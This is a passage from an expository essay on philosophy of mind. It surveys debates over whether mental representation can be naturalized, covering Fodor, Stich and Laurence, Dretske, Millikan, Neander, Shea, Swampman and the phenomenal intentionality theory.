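The substitute may not count as representation. Fodor defended a similar notion, which he called *narrow content*. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, suspect that mental states sorted by narrow content can't be true or false. Anna and her copy share a state that is about Ben in Anna's surroundings and about another man in her copy's. Apart from any surroundings, the state doesn't seem to be about either man. The property that helps move Anna's arm would then lack the accuracy conditions that make a belief a representation.

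*It Is What You Think* rejects the assumption that a state's causal powers depend only on what is inside the head. If we describe what Anna does as accusing Ben, rather than as producing sounds, her state has a different effect from her copy's, because her copy accuses someone else. Fodor thought we should compare causal powers only in the same surroundings. If you can lift a chair and I can't, this doesn't show that your biceps are stronger than mine, because my chair may be nailed to the floor. Similarly, if Anna had lived on her copy's planet, she would have accused her copy's flatmate instead of Ben.

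Metaphysical primitivists can also say that content has effects of its own. But if those effects go beyond what the physical causes would have produced, physical causes don't fully determine how Anna's arm moves, and neuroscientists have found no sign of such a gap. This is a problem for metaphysical primitivism, but it gives much less support to the general demand for a reduction, because many reductions would leave the causal role of content just as puzzling.

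### Stich and Laurence on naturalizing

Philosophers often say that a theory which showed representation to be "really something else" would *naturalize* it. Stich and Laurence suspect that most of those who worry about naturalizing representation have no clear idea what it would involve. For each possible meaning of the word, they ask whether anything terrible would follow if we couldn't naturalize representation in that sense, such as that nobody believes anything, that beliefs cause nothing, or that there can be no laws of psychology. They also ask whether there is any reason to think that we can't. They argue that the answers are never both "yes".

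Naturalizing representation might mean giving a conceptual analysis of it. We have good reason to expect this to fail, but nothing terrible would follow. Fodor himself thought that attempts to define words almost always fail, even for words as ordinary as "paint" and "pig", and nobody concludes from this that there are no pigs. Psychologists have theories of concepts that don't involve definitions. On one of them, your concept of a dog consists of detailed descriptions of particular dogs, and you decide whether something is a dog by comparing it with them. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of "cause" or "law" either, but that doesn't threaten causes or laws. Even if "shoot" and "die" have no definitions, John Wilkes Booth's shot caused Lincoln to die, and physicists can state laws about force and mass without being able to define either word. So conceptual primitivism, if true, gives us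 no reason to doubt that there are beliefs.

Fodor later weakened his demand and asked only for sufficient conditions for representing something. Stich and Laurence point out that such conditions are too easy to supply. For example, if a sound is Laurence's most recent utterance of "Madonna is daring", then it is about Madonna. This condition is sufficient and doesn't mention meaning, and anyone could write as many others like it as they wanted. A list of them would have the same fault as Field's list of valences.

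Naturalizing could also mean finding an *essential property*, the scientific nature that all instances of a kind share, as all gold has atomic number 79. Stich and Laurence reply that nobody expects to find an essential property of couches, wars or famines, yet all of these exist. They also doubt that inflation or biological fitness has one, though both appear in scientific laws.

They also see no good reason to expect failure in this case. Philosophers who argue that science has no place for beliefs usually start from the common-sense view of beliefs. But the idea of essential properties comes with a theory of reference according to which people can talk about a kind of thing even if they are badly wrong about it. People talked about gold long before they knew its atomic number, and many of their beliefs about it may have been false. If that theory is right, the common-sense view of beliefs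 may also be wrong, and beliefs may lack the features that seem to exclude them from science.

Stich and Laurence then turn to supervenience, which Fodor mentioned in his brackets. Identity is a stronger relation, so if nothing terrible follows from a failure of supervenience, a failure of identity is harmless too. They start with the present physical state of people's bodies, and Anna and her copy show that what people represent doesn't supervene on it. But being a genuine El Greco or a real $100 bill, which has to come from the US Treasury, doesn't supervene on an object's present physical state either. They think the same is true of HIV, which people don't make. If explorers on Mars found a molecule that matched HIV atom for atom, it wouldn't, in their view, be HIV unless it shared an ancestry with the virus on Earth. Yet HIV exists, and there may well be a law about how it destroys cells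 of the immune system.

Adding more physical properties to the comparison makes little difference if we add only those that appear in physical laws. Anna has dealt with Ben rather than with his counterpart, but that fact is unlikely to appear in any law of physics. We could instead allow every property that doesn't involve meaning or representation, including an object's location and its whole history. Two objects that shared all of those would be a single object, and an object can't differ from itself, so representation would have to supervene on these properties. This reading best fits the wording of Fodor's brackets, but it is compatible with everyone's view, so he presumably meant something stronger.

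A stronger relation, *global supervenience*, compares whole possible worlds instead of objects within one world. What people represent supervenes globally on the physical if any two worlds that match physically also match in what everyone in them represents. Stich and Laurence describe a world that is physically just like ours at this moment but began a few seconds ago, so it never had a Caesar for anyone to have beliefs about. The example isn't convincing, because it compares only how the two worlds are now. If their physical pasts also had to match, the world without Caesar wouldn't match ours. Their other example is a world that matches ours in everything except representation, and in which the American politician Dan Quayle is a mindless robot. They think such a world is logically possible, but that wouldn't show that the real Quayle has no thoughts.

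Stich and Laurence's argument is weakest where it depends on the kind of possibility involved. Physicalists may grant that the world with the mindless Quayle involves no contradiction, but still deny that such a world could really exist, just as there couldn't be water without H2O. Stich and Laurence expect this reply to lead into "a metaphysical swamp", and add that nobody has given a plausible reason to think such worlds are possible in this stricter sense. But metaphysical primitivists may well think they have one. If only a basic law of nature ties Quayle's thoughts to his brain, then a world without that law might match ours physically and contain no thoughts. An argument for metaphysical primitivism could therefore be a reason to expect that representation doesn't supervene on the physical in the strict sense.

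That failure would imply that physicalism is false, but people might still have beliefs. To conclude that nobody has beliefs, we would also have to hold that only what the physical facts determine is real. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer took this position, writing that we shouldn't accept that there are psychological facts unless we are prepared to say that physical facts completely determine them. But this is very close to Fodor's second premise, which Boghossian asked him to justify.

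### Valuable or indispensable

Fodor has a better reason to treat beliefs differently from couches. Jones and colleagues note that no science recognises comfortable chairs or rewarding friendships, but that this is no reason to doubt they exist. On their reading, Fodor thought beliefs were different because we use them to explain what people do. If no respectable science recognises beliefs, those explanations are false. We still call calm people phlegmatic, though nobody now thinks they have too much phlegm. We might likewise go on talking about beliefs without meaning it literally, but then it would hardly matter whether beliefs exist.

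This is a good reason to want a science that includes beliefs, but not yet a reason to demand a reduction. A science can be respectable before anyone has reduced its main notions, as chemistry was before anyone could explain valence. Burge argues that the psychology of perception is already such a science. Fodor, by contrast, wrote that if it turned out to be impossible to give the science of belief a physical basis, "we should stop spending the taxpayer's money." *Should Intentionality be Naturalized?* describes this as a continuing dispute among people sympathetic to naturalism, some of whom, like Fodor, think that a naturalistic view of the world requires a successful reduction.

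The claim that a reduction would be valuable is much easier to defend than the claim that representation is unreal without one. Stich and Laurence accept that naturalizing representation might be an impressive achievement. A reduction would remove Boghossian's puzzle about molecules and opinions, and might settle disputed cases such as whether a fuel gauge represents anything when nobody relies on it. Field adds in his comparison that scientists have often found explanations of this kind by refusing to give up.

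The stronger claim depends on Fodor's second premise, and the best support for that premise is the past success of physical explanation. If physical explanation failed for representation, that support would be weaker, and we would have to choose between the claim that people have beliefs and the claim that everything real depends on what physics describes. The first is surely better supported, because we rely on it whenever we predict that someone who wants milk and thinks it is in the fridge will open the fridge door.

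So even a long record of failure would count against physicalism before it counted against belief. Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget claim that "not much progress has been made" towards a naturalistic explanation of intentionality, but Piccinini (2023) disagrees in *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*. To judge between them, we need to look at the theories themselves.

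## Explaining representation by causes, functions and structure

A frog will shoot its tongue at almost anything small, dark and moving. Suppose a detector in its visual system triggers the tongue, and the detector fires 95 times at flies and 5 times at plastic pellets. We would naturally say that the detector represents flies and that the frog made five mistakes. A reductive theory has to explain what makes this so without appealing to meaning or representation. Most such theories are attempts to fix a fault in an earlier one, and they differ on what the frog's detector represents.

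### The disjunction problem

The simplest causal theory holds that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. This is partly right. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example from Dennis Stampe, who helped start modern work on causal theories in 1977. A photograph of Judy may look just as much like her identical twin Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because Judy was in front of the camera.

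But flies and pellets both cause the frog's detector to fire, so on this theory the detector represents "fly or pellet", and all 100 firings are correct. Whatever causes a state becomes part of what it represents, so no state can misrepresent anything. Fodor made this famous as the *disjunction problem*, so called because the theory produces contents joined by "or" where it shouldn't. Carnap's definition of meaning faced the same problem in the example of Karl and the fox.

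Counting only the most frequent cause does not single out flies as what the frog's firings represent. Flies caused 95 of the 100 firings and pellets caused 5, but something small, dark and moving caused all 100, and so did a certain kind of light pattern on the frog's retina. The count would also change if the frog moved to a laboratory with nothing but pellets in it. Responding to a pellet would then no longer be a mistake, and it is hard to believe that moving the frog could change that.

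Some causes of a thought don't even look like what the thought is about. If someone asks Anna what she takes in her coffee, the question makes her think of milk, but she hasn't mistaken the question for milk. So a causal theory has to separate the causes that fix a state's content from many other kinds.

Stampe suggested counting only the causes that operate in normal conditions. Twelve rings in a tree stump mean that the tree lived for twelve years, provided the weather was normal. If normal conditions for frogs exclude experimenters, pellets no longer count. The light pattern on the retina still does, because flies activate the detector through that pattern even in normal conditions. Fodor also asked why the detector should represent "fly" rather than "fly in normal conditions", and why it should go on representing the same thing when conditions are bad.

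### Dretske's indicators

Fred Dretske started from *indication*. One thing indicates another if, given certain background conditions, it never occurs without the other. Smoke in a forest, for example, indicates fire. Indication cannot be false, because if there is no fire, the smoke didn't indicate one.

In 1981, Dretske proposed that a state gets its content from its causes during a learning period, so that the state could be mistaken when something else causes it later. Mendelovici and Bourget, in *Naturalizing intentionality*, repeat Fodor's objection that a cow on a dark night could also cause a child's horse thoughts during the learning period, so those thoughts would mean "horse or cow on a dark night".

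Dretske then proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A fuel gauge with a stuck needle still has the function of indicating the fuel level. Learning can give an animal's states functions without a designer. Suppose a dog has a state that indicates that the fridge is open, and the dog learns to run to the kitchen whenever it is in that state. The state now controls the dog's movements because of what it indicates, and indicating this has become its function.

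The difficulty is to say exactly which function a state has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* retells Dretske's own example of an ocean bacterium that oxygen would kill. Its tiny magnets line up with the earth's magnetic field and so guide it down into mud without oxygen. If we hold a bar magnet above the bacterium, it swims up and dies. That looks like misrepresentation if the magnets have the function of indicating where there is no oxygen. But if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked correctly.

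Dretske replied in 1986 that a state has a determinate content only if the animal can learn any number of new ways of detecting the same thing. The dog might learn to recognise an open fridge by its light, its hum or its smell, so its state can't have the function of indicating a fixed list of nearer causes. The frog's detector, however, is presumably innate and has only one way of picking out flies, so by this standard it is indeterminate whether it represents flies, small dark things or patterns of light. Dretske seems to have dropped the requirement later, perhaps because it would rule out all innate perception, but without it the problem returns.

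### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor wanted a theory that didn't rely on functions. He noticed that mistakes depend on correct uses, but not the reverse. Anna sometimes mistakes oat milk in a jug for milk. She does so only because milk makes her think of milk and oat milk looks like it.

Fodor assumed that people think in mental symbols. On his theory, one of Anna's symbols means "milk" if it meets these conditions:

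- It is a law, perhaps one with exceptions, that milk causes the symbol to occur.
- If anything else causes the symbol to occur, that link depends on the link with milk. If milk stopped causing the symbol, the other thing would stop too.
- The link with milk doesn't depend on any of the others. Each of them could break while milk went on causing the symbol.

This is *asymmetric dependence*. Fodor also put it in terms of possible worlds. Some world in which only milk causes the symbol must be more like ours than any world in which other things cause the symbol and milk doesn't.

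The theory seems to give the wrong answer for the frog, or at least an answer other than "fly". If all flies turned white overnight, the detector would ignore them but still fire at pellets, so its link with pellets doesn't depend on its link with flies. Both depend on its link with small, dark, moving things. The detector therefore apparently represents small, dark, moving things, which would make the five pellet firings correct.

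The detector may even represent patterns of light on the retina, since small dark things affect it only by casting those patterns. Fodor had an answer to this problem in the human case. With the right background beliefs, almost any glimpse, sound or smell can make someone think of a cow, so there is no definite list of sensory patterns that the symbol for cows could mean. But a frog presumably has no theories about flies, so his answer doesn't work for frogs.

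Even for people, it is unclear whether the dependence runs only one way. In *A Theory of Reference*, Hilary Putnam considers impostors who pretend to be soldiers and so lead others to use the word "soldier". He thinks that if impostors stopped having this effect, the most likely reason would be that the word had changed its meaning, in which case real soldiers would no longer lead people to use it either. Fodor could say that people might instead become very good at spotting impostors. Putnam replies that a world in which nobody is ever fooled is very unlike ours.

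Putnam also imagines a word, "superbillionaire", for anyone with at least a hundred billion dollars. If the few superbillionaires hid their wealth and avoided the word, they might never cause anyone to use it, but it would still refer to them. Fodor could restrict his theory to words without definitions. But according to Putnam, we can only find out which words have definitions by interpreting the language, and Fodor wanted a theory that did not depend on interpretation.

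### A situation with only one cause

Boghossian argues more generally that asymmetric dependence requires a situation in which only milk can cause Anna's milk symbol, and that nobody can specify such a situation in the terms Fodor allows.

On this theory, a symbol has to mean whatever causes it in the nearest world where only one kind of thing does. To see why, suppose that milk, oat milk and white paint all cause the symbol. In some nearby worlds only milk and oat milk cause it, and in others only milk and paint do, but milk doesn't cause it alone in any nearby world. We could then conclude that the symbol's causes always include milk together with something else, but not that the other links depend on milk in particular. The theory would therefore give us no reason to think the symbol means "milk" rather than some complicated combination of the three.

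Fodor replied that such worlds break the laws that actually govern our symbols, whereas older theories relied on ideal situations that those laws permit. Boghossian accepts this difference but gives three reasons for thinking it doesn't matter.

**Undetectable differences.** Suppose Pluto has plenty of a substance, ABC, which isn't H2O but differs from it noticeably only in gravity as strong as that inside a black hole, where no human could survive. "Water" doesn't refer to ABC, because it refers to the kind of stuff that makes up most of our local samples. But in any situation people could be in, ABC would cause them to think "water" just as H2O does. So the theory implies that "water" means "H2O or ABC".

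Fodor responded by adding the condition that a symbol can mean only things that have actually caused it, which excludes the ABC on Pluto. Boghossian objects that, because there are no unicorns to cause a symbol, a symbol for unicorns would have to be built out of other symbols, whereas Fodor's original theory could treat it like any other. The condition also fails if we imagine traces of ABC in our own lakes. ABC would then be an impurity in water, as fool's gold is an impurity in a sample of gold, but it would still satisfy the condition.

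**Background beliefs.** Suppose Anna sees a currawong, a black and white bird, in Australia. She might think "magpie" because she believes that there are no currawongs in Australia, or because the Pope has told her that it is a magpie and she believes whatever he tells her. With suitable beliefs, almost anything could make her think "magpie". A situation in which only magpies could make her think it would have to exclude an endless variety of beliefs, and we would have to describe that situation without mentioning beliefs. Boghossian adds that we could never confirm that we had found such a situation, because we would have to know which physical conditions each of the unwanted beliefs requires, and a theory of content was supposed to tell us that.

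XYZ is another imaginary liquid, which people can't normally tell from water. Fodor thought that a world where only H2O causes "water" thoughts is nearer to ours than one where only XYZ does. Both worlds require a change that makes the liquids easy to tell apart, but the XYZ world also requires changing people's intention to use "water" for the same kind of stuff as their local samples. Boghossian replies that making the liquids easy to tell apart may take a larger change in one world than in the other. A tiny alteration to our noses might make XYZ stink, while making H2O unmistakable might take enormous changes. If we measure nearness by physical change, the XYZ world could then be nearer. Giving more weight to the change of intention would rely on intentions, which are among the things the theory is meant to explain.

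The point about confirmation is the weakest, because a theory can be true even if nobody can check it case by case, and scientists often accept a theory because it explains a lot, without verifying every application. The problem about nearness is much harder to avoid, because asymmetric dependence has no definite meaning until someone says which worlds are near. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* also argues that Fodor can't rely on imagined examples that meet his conditions, and must consider whether the laws governing real thinkers' symbols meet them.

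A theory of content need not rely on an ideal situation. Boghossian quickly dismisses theories based on biological functions, assuming that they take a state to represent whatever causes it when everything works properly. He rightly objects that thinking about horses can lead someone to think about cows without anything having gone wrong. But Ruth Millikan's theory, the best known of this type, doesn't define representation that way.

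### Millikan and the frog's dinner

Theories that base content on functions are called *teleosemantic*, and they need an account of functions that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* traces one explanation of this difference to Larry Wright, who proposed that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there.

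This counts too many effects as functions. If a man grabs an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go, he keeps holding the pole because the current runs through him, but conducting current isn't the function of his grip. Karen Neander and others therefore appeal to selection. On their view, the function of a heart is to do what earlier hearts did that led natural selection to favour them. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has this function, so we can say it is malfunctioning. Defenders of teleosemantics hope to explain misrepresentation in a similar way.

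Millikan's explanation starts from how an organism uses a representation. The frog's visual system produces the firings, and the part that controls the tongue, which Millikan calls the *consumer*, responds to them. Frogs have this consumer because it brought in food for earlier frogs. What the detector represents depends on what had to be true when it fired for the consumer to succeed in this way. Food had to be within reach, so the detector represents frog food, and the five firings at pellets are errors.

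The detector needn't be reliable. If the numbers were the other way round, with 5 flies and 95 pellets, those 5 flies might still be what kept frogs alive, and the detector would still represent food. The same applies to alarms. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Even if there is usually no danger and they waste some energy diving, the slap still represents danger. Millikan's theory also implies that the detector doesn't represent patterns of light on the retina, because those patterns didn't feed frogs.

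Critics object that the theory makes contents too specific. Snapping at a fly didn't help earlier frogs if the fly carried a disease or a crow was waiting nearby, so the theory may imply that the detector represents healthy food with no crow around. Millikan replies that a representation can't have such a specific content unless the visual system can respond to something that carries information about diseases and crows, and the frog's can't.

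Paul Pietroski presses a related point with a story about the kimu, colour-blind creatures whose predators, the snorf, hunt in the valleys at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that they enjoy and that red things cause. These kimu climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise, and so happen to escape the snorf. Natural selection favours the mutation for this reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, and the kimu don't represent red at all. Yet they would walk towards a red flag planted in the middle of a crowd of snorf. Millikan accepts what her theory implies about the kimu. She points out that nutritiousness is invisible, so if animals can represent food by sight, they must be able to represent properties that don't cause their representations.

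### Neander and what the frog can see

On Neander's theory, the kimu represent red. Sensory systems have the function of responding to certain things by going into certain states, and she holds that each state represents what the system has the function of responding to in that way. A frog's visual system can respond to something's being small, dark and moving but not to its being nutritious as such, so natural selection can't have favoured it for responding to nutritiousness. The detector therefore represents a small, dark, moving thing.

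Neander adds a condition to exclude the pattern of light. The visual system has the function of responding to the light, but only as a means of responding to the external object, not the other way round. Researchers still dispute whether this works. Peter Schulte modified the theory to deal with difficult cases such as smell, and a forthcoming paper by Lance Balthazar, listed on PhilArchive, challenges Schulte's version with examples from colour vision.

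On Neander's theory, all 100 firings are correct. Errors are still possible, so the original problem does not return. Frogs with certain kinds of brain damage, for example, snap at experimenters' hands and at their own legs, which aren't small. Neander also argues that her answer fits the science better, because theories of vision generally hold that an animal must represent an object's visible features before anything deeper.

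### Shea and structural correspondence

Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory starts from outcomes that a system produces in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. These outcomes must also have persisted because of natural selection, learning or their contribution to the system's survival. Producing such an outcome is the system's *task function*. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't have a task function, but one that also closes them when the light changes just about does.

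A system with a task function has representations if it produces the outcome using internal states that stand in *exploitable relations* to its surroundings, such as correlation. The frog's task is presumably to catch food, and the detector helps because its firing correlates with food being in front of the frog. So the detector probably represents food or a fly, much as it does on Millikan's account, and the pellet firings are errors. Because of this similarity, Shea may also have to account for the crow.

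The other main exploitable relation is *structural correspondence*. On a street map, the distances between the marks mirror the distances between the houses. Millikan's example is the honey bee's dance, which varies in direction and length with the direction and distance of nectar. A single detector that either fires or doesn't has too little structure to mirror anything. But if the frog has many detectors, and neighbouring ones respond to neighbouring places, their arrangement mirrors the arrangement of those places, and the frog can use this to aim its tongue. The correspondence helps to explain how the frog represents *where* something is, but not how it represents *what* is there.

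Structural correspondence can't determine content by itself, because such correspondences are too common. A street map might fit a street in another town equally well, just as Judy's photograph also fits Trudy. Shea therefore requires that the system use the correspondence to perform its task.

| Theory | What the frog's detector represents | The five pellet firings |
|---|---|---|
| Simple causal theory | Fly or pellet | Correct |
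| Dretske (1986) | Nothing determinate | Unsettled |
| Fodor | Small, dark, moving thing, or a pattern of light | Correct |
| Millikan | Frog food | Errors |
| Neander | Small, dark, moving thing | Correct |
| Shea | Probably food or a fly | Errors |

### Too many candidates

Fodor argued that teleosemantics can't determine whether a frog's detector represents flies or small dark things. If everything small, dark and moving in the frog's pond is a fly, then a frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small dark things do equally well. A more serious version of the problem doesn't need that assumption. The detector helped earlier frogs because it responded to small dark things, which led them to catch flies, which fed them. Every step helped to preserve the detector, so we could describe its function in terms of any of them.

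Millikan and Neander each answer with a principle for choosing one step, but they choose different steps. Nicholas Agar combines the steps, so that the detector represents small, dark, moving food. Manolo Martínez proposes that it represents the natural kind that explains why those features go together, which would be something like "fly".

Karl Bergman instead accepts that the frog's content is somewhat indeterminate, and notes that this would explain why philosophers keep disagreeing about it. This seems reasonable for frogs. We have no independent evidence that a frog distinguishes flies from food in the way that Anna does, so a theory that leaves the frog's content indeterminate may not have missed anything. The indeterminacy would be a much worse problem if it also applied to people.

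In an online discussion that began with Piccinini's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan adapts an example from Quine. Wherever there is a cow, there are also undetached parts of a cow, so anything that connects our thoughts with cows also connects them with undetached cow parts. Such a connection alone therefore can't explain why we think about cows rather than their undetached parts. Dan Ryder replies that the best explanation of why natural selection favoured our visual system mentions whole objects, not their undetached parts, just as we say that protons attract electrons, not that undetached parts of protons do. Ryder admits he is assuming that some explanations are objectively more natural than others. But if none are, the difficulty isn't special to theories of content.

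For some perceptions, none of the candidates seems right. Mendelovici and Bourget point out that purple looks like a mixture of other colours, while blue doesn't. Yet the ways purple and blue surfaces reflect light don't differ like this. If our colour experiences represent what they respond to, it is odd that they make it look so different from how it is. A defender could say that we represent the surface's physical properties but that our experience presents them in a special way, as "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" present Venus in different ways. Mendelovici and Bourget answer that the way of presenting would then account entirely for how the colours look.

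### Swampman

Donald Davidson imagined a chance collision of particles that produces an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. Nobody designed Swampman or copied him from Davidson, and he has no ancestors, but Davidson's friends wouldn't notice any difference. On the theories of Millikan, Neander and Dretske, functions depend on history, so none of Swampman's parts has a function. His brain states therefore represent nothing, which many people find absurd.

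Some defenders of teleosemantics think we should distrust this reaction. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye has a history of selection, so we automatically attribute functions to whatever looks like an eye, and perhaps we attribute thoughts to Swampman for the same reason. Millikan and Neander also argue that we may be able to imagine a Swampman with thoughts even though there couldn't be one, just as people could once imagine water without H2O, which is also impossible.

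David Papineau offers a different defence, claiming only that representation depends on selection in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Schulte objects that if thoughts could exist without a history of selection, such a history can't be what thoughts consist in.

Others have changed the account of functions instead. Bence Nanay ties a part's function to what *would* help the organism now. Piccinini ties it to regular contributions to goals such as survival and reproduction. On Nanay's theory, Swampman's heart has a function as soon as he exists, and so may his brain states. Changing the account of functions doesn't remove every such case. Mendelovici and Bourget describe a copy of your brain that appears by chance in space, inside a life-support box that allows no contact with anything outside. It seems to them that the brain would at first have many of your mental states, though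 it isn't tracking anything.

These cases are some evidence against theories that rely on history, but little evidence for primitivism. We feel sure that Swampman has thoughts because his brain is exactly like Davidson's, which is a reason to think that thoughts depend on brains rather than on nothing.

### Tomorrow, quarks and democracy

Representation is easier to explain in frogs than in people. Tomorrow does not cause our thoughts about tomorrow. Quarks are everywhere, so natural selection can't have favoured a brain state for occurring only when quarks are present. It is also hard to see how representing democracy could have helped our distant ancestors survive.

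Defenders reply that functions can come from learning as well as natural selection, and that a mechanism can pass its function on to new products. An octopus, for example, has a mechanism for matching its skin to its surroundings. If it settles on a seabed that no octopus has seen before, its skin pattern may be new, but the pattern still has the function of hiding the octopus there. Millikan suggests that our learning mechanisms similarly give functions to new concepts. A mechanism that evolved for recognising faces can acquire the purpose of recognising a particular person's face.

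Papineau's theory begins with desires, which represent what they have the function of bringing about. Anna's desire for milk, for example, represents her getting milk. If this desire and a belief lead her to go to the fridge, the belief represents the condition that guarantees she will get milk, which is that there is milk in the fridge. Some desires have no history, as when John wants to bury his broken phone under a magnolia tree, which nobody has wanted to do before. Papineau could say that this desire is made up of concepts that got their contents from more ordinary beliefs and desires.

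These replies are promising but lack detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that no naturalistic theory yet makes it clear how we think about democracy, or even carburettors, and adds that this problem isn't unique to teleosemantics.

### The argument from track record

Philosophers have been working on these theories since the 1970s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no proposal has general agreement. Objections such as the disjunction problem once looked like technical details, but they have multiplied and lasted, which Mendelovici and Bourget think suggests a deeper problem. According to one contributor to the online discussion, William Lycan wrote of a "dismal history of failure" and considered it the best argument for dualism. In the same discussion, Ken Aizawa said he knew of no major advances since 1993. Egan doubted that minor changes to the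 existing theories would help.

Piccinini suggested in that discussion that the partial progress so far was encouraging, and in 2023 he listed more recent progress. He favours the view that the brain contains structural representations that simulate parts of the world, and that neuroscientists can observe them. To explain thoughts about things that don't exist, he proposes that the brain recombines its representations and keeps track of how far the result departs from its simulation of the real world. A child could in this way imagine a unicorn by combining representations of a horse and a horn, without mistaking the unicorn for a real animal.

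Mendelovici and Bourget replied that this may be progress on a different problem. They agree that psychologists and neuroscientists need a notion of representation, and that theories like Piccinini's may explain it. But they want an explanation of what we notice in ourselves when we see a blue cup or think that two and two make four, and they say nobody has shown that simulations or functions are enough for that. Piccinini answered that he wants to explain the same thing. He accepts that a full account of conscious thought must involve consciousness, but thinks we also have unconscious beliefs and desires, and that his approach helps explain them.

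The record of attempted reductions gives primitivists some support. If representation is basic, we should expect every reduction to fail, and so far none has clearly succeeded. But we should expect much the same record if the problem is just difficult, as explaining valence was. The theories also haven't all failed in the same way. Boghossian's objections to Fodor's theory are severe, while the main complaint about Millikan's and Neander's treatments of the frog is that they give different answers to a question that may not have a definite answer. Both of these theories have the most difficulty with human thought, where much work remains.

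A primitivist has no better account of the frog. If nothing further makes its detector represent one thing rather than another, it is hard to see how anyone could find out whether it was wrong about the pellets. And even if all these theories failed, that wouldn't show that representation is primitive. Mendelovici and Bourget, who press the argument from failure, conclude that philosophers should have looked for the explanation in consciousness instead of in our connections with the world around us.

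## Explaining representation by consciousness

When Anna looks at a blue cup, there is something it is like for her to see it. Philosophers call this felt side of the mind *phenomenal consciousness*, and it is also present in pains, moods and mental images. According to the *phenomenal intentionality theory*, Anna's experience represents a blue cup because of what it is like to have it. The theory holds that everything else that represents, including her memories and the note on her fridge, gets at least part of its content from experiences.

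This theory opposes a view that Horgan and Tienson (2002) attribute to many philosophers, that pains and itches have a feel but aren't about anything, while beliefs are about things regardless of what they feel like. If it is a mistake to separate the two in this way, then theories that explain representation by causes and biological functions may have left out the most important factor, consciousness.

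### How the versions differ

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three claims about how much intentionality comes from consciousness:

- **Weak:** Some states represent what they do purely because of what it is like to be in them.
- **Moderate:** Some states do, and all other intentional states get their content at least partly from those.
- **Strong:** There are no other intentional states.

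Most defenders accept the moderate claim, which implies that all original intentionality comes from consciousness. The weak claim is much less ambitious, since someone could accept it and still think that a frog's detector represents flies for reasons unrelated to consciousness.

Defenders also disagree about how an experience comes to have its content. In *Reply to Philip Woodward's Review of The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*, Mendelovici (2019) identifies the felt state with the representing state. Others think that the felt state grounds the representing state. Since grounding runs in only one direction, the most basic felt states can't already be intentional, so this second view offers a reduction of intentionality to something else. Identity runs in both directions, so the first view gives a reduction only if the description in terms of feel is more basic, as "H2O" is more basic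 than "water".

### Accuracy without an interpreter

Suppose it looks to Anna as if there is an X-shaped mark on the wall. The way things look to her is accurate if the mark is there and inaccurate if it isn't. Charles Siewert argued in 1998 that having the experience is enough to give it these accuracy conditions. A stuck fuel gauge may be wrong only because drivers rely on it, but Anna's experience can be right or wrong without anyone reading or relying on it. If Siewert is correct, some states have accuracy conditions just because of how things seem to the person in them.

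Siewert considers whether Anna always adds an interpretation to her experience without noticing, and rejects various possible sources for one. Brie Gertler's objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, is harder to answer. She objects that experiences and contents would go together just as reliably if the content produced the feel. Some philosophers do explain consciousness by representation in this way, and Siewert's example doesn't show which explains the other.

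Horgan and Tienson try to show how much of the mind depends on felt character. When you see a red pen on a table, part of what the experience is like is that the red belongs to the pen and the pen lies in a room at some distance from you. They argue that two people whose experiences match throughout their lives must therefore share the contents of their perceptions. The two will also share many beliefs about what they perceive, because accepting that something is so has a feel of its own, and through those beliefs they will share many others. Even if we grant every step, the argument supports only the weak claim, because there could still be intentional states with no link to experience.

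Experience alone also does not settle whom a belief is about. Anna and her atom-for-atom copy on the distant planet presumably have the same experiences, yet one has a belief about Ben and the other about Ben's copy. Brian Loar held that an experience only purports to refer to something, and that the thinker's surroundings determine what it refers to, if anything. Katalin Farkas thinks that a theory of intentionality can do without this appeal to surroundings. She could perhaps use Chisholm's idea that each woman attributes to herself the property of having exactly one flatmate, who finished the milk. The two women would then share a content that might be true of one and false of the other.

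### Contents that causes leave open

Defenders of the phenomenal theory think it can solve the problem of undetached cow parts, which they usually state in terms of rabbits. They argue that a Martian who knew every physical fact about Earth couldn't tell whether we were thinking about rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. But we can tell, and on their theory this is because the two thoughts feel different.

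This requires thoughts to have a distinctive feel beyond that of the words and images that may accompany them. Many philosophers doubt that they do. Even some who accept the phenomenal theory, such as Loar and Adam Pautz, find phenomenal intentionality only in perception and other sensory states.

The argument also implies that physicalism is false, which many people will find hard to accept. If all the physical facts together don't determine what we are thinking about, but our experience does, then the physical facts don't determine our experience either. The phenomenal theory alone doesn't imply that physicalism is false, because it leaves open what consciousness depends on. A physicalist who likes the theory should probably say that the Martian overlooked something, but then she can't use the Martian to show that the physical facts don't determine what we are thinking about.

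John Searle argued that no unconscious fact about a person's brain, behaviour or surroundings could make thinking of Venus as Hesperus different from thinking of it as Phosphorus, and that only consciousness could. Robert Van Gulick replied that Searle had tacitly built consciousness into his notion of how a thought presents its object. On a more neutral understanding of that notion, the two thoughts might differ because they play different parts in a person's reasoning. The person might expect to see Hesperus in the evening, for example, and Phosphorus in the morning.

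### Tastes, colours and grief

Besides the mismatch between how purple looks and how purple surfaces reflect light, Mendelovici and Bourget describe one that Pautz found in taste. The sweetener aspartame has *stereoisomers*, molecules made of the same atoms joined in the same order but arranged differently in space. Some of them are chemically very similar to aspartame but taste very different, while many quite dissimilar chemicals all taste bitter. If our tastes represented the chemicals that cause them, it would be strange for them to misrepresent the similarities between those chemicals so badly. On the phenomenal theory, an experience of bitterness represents the quality we notice when we have it.

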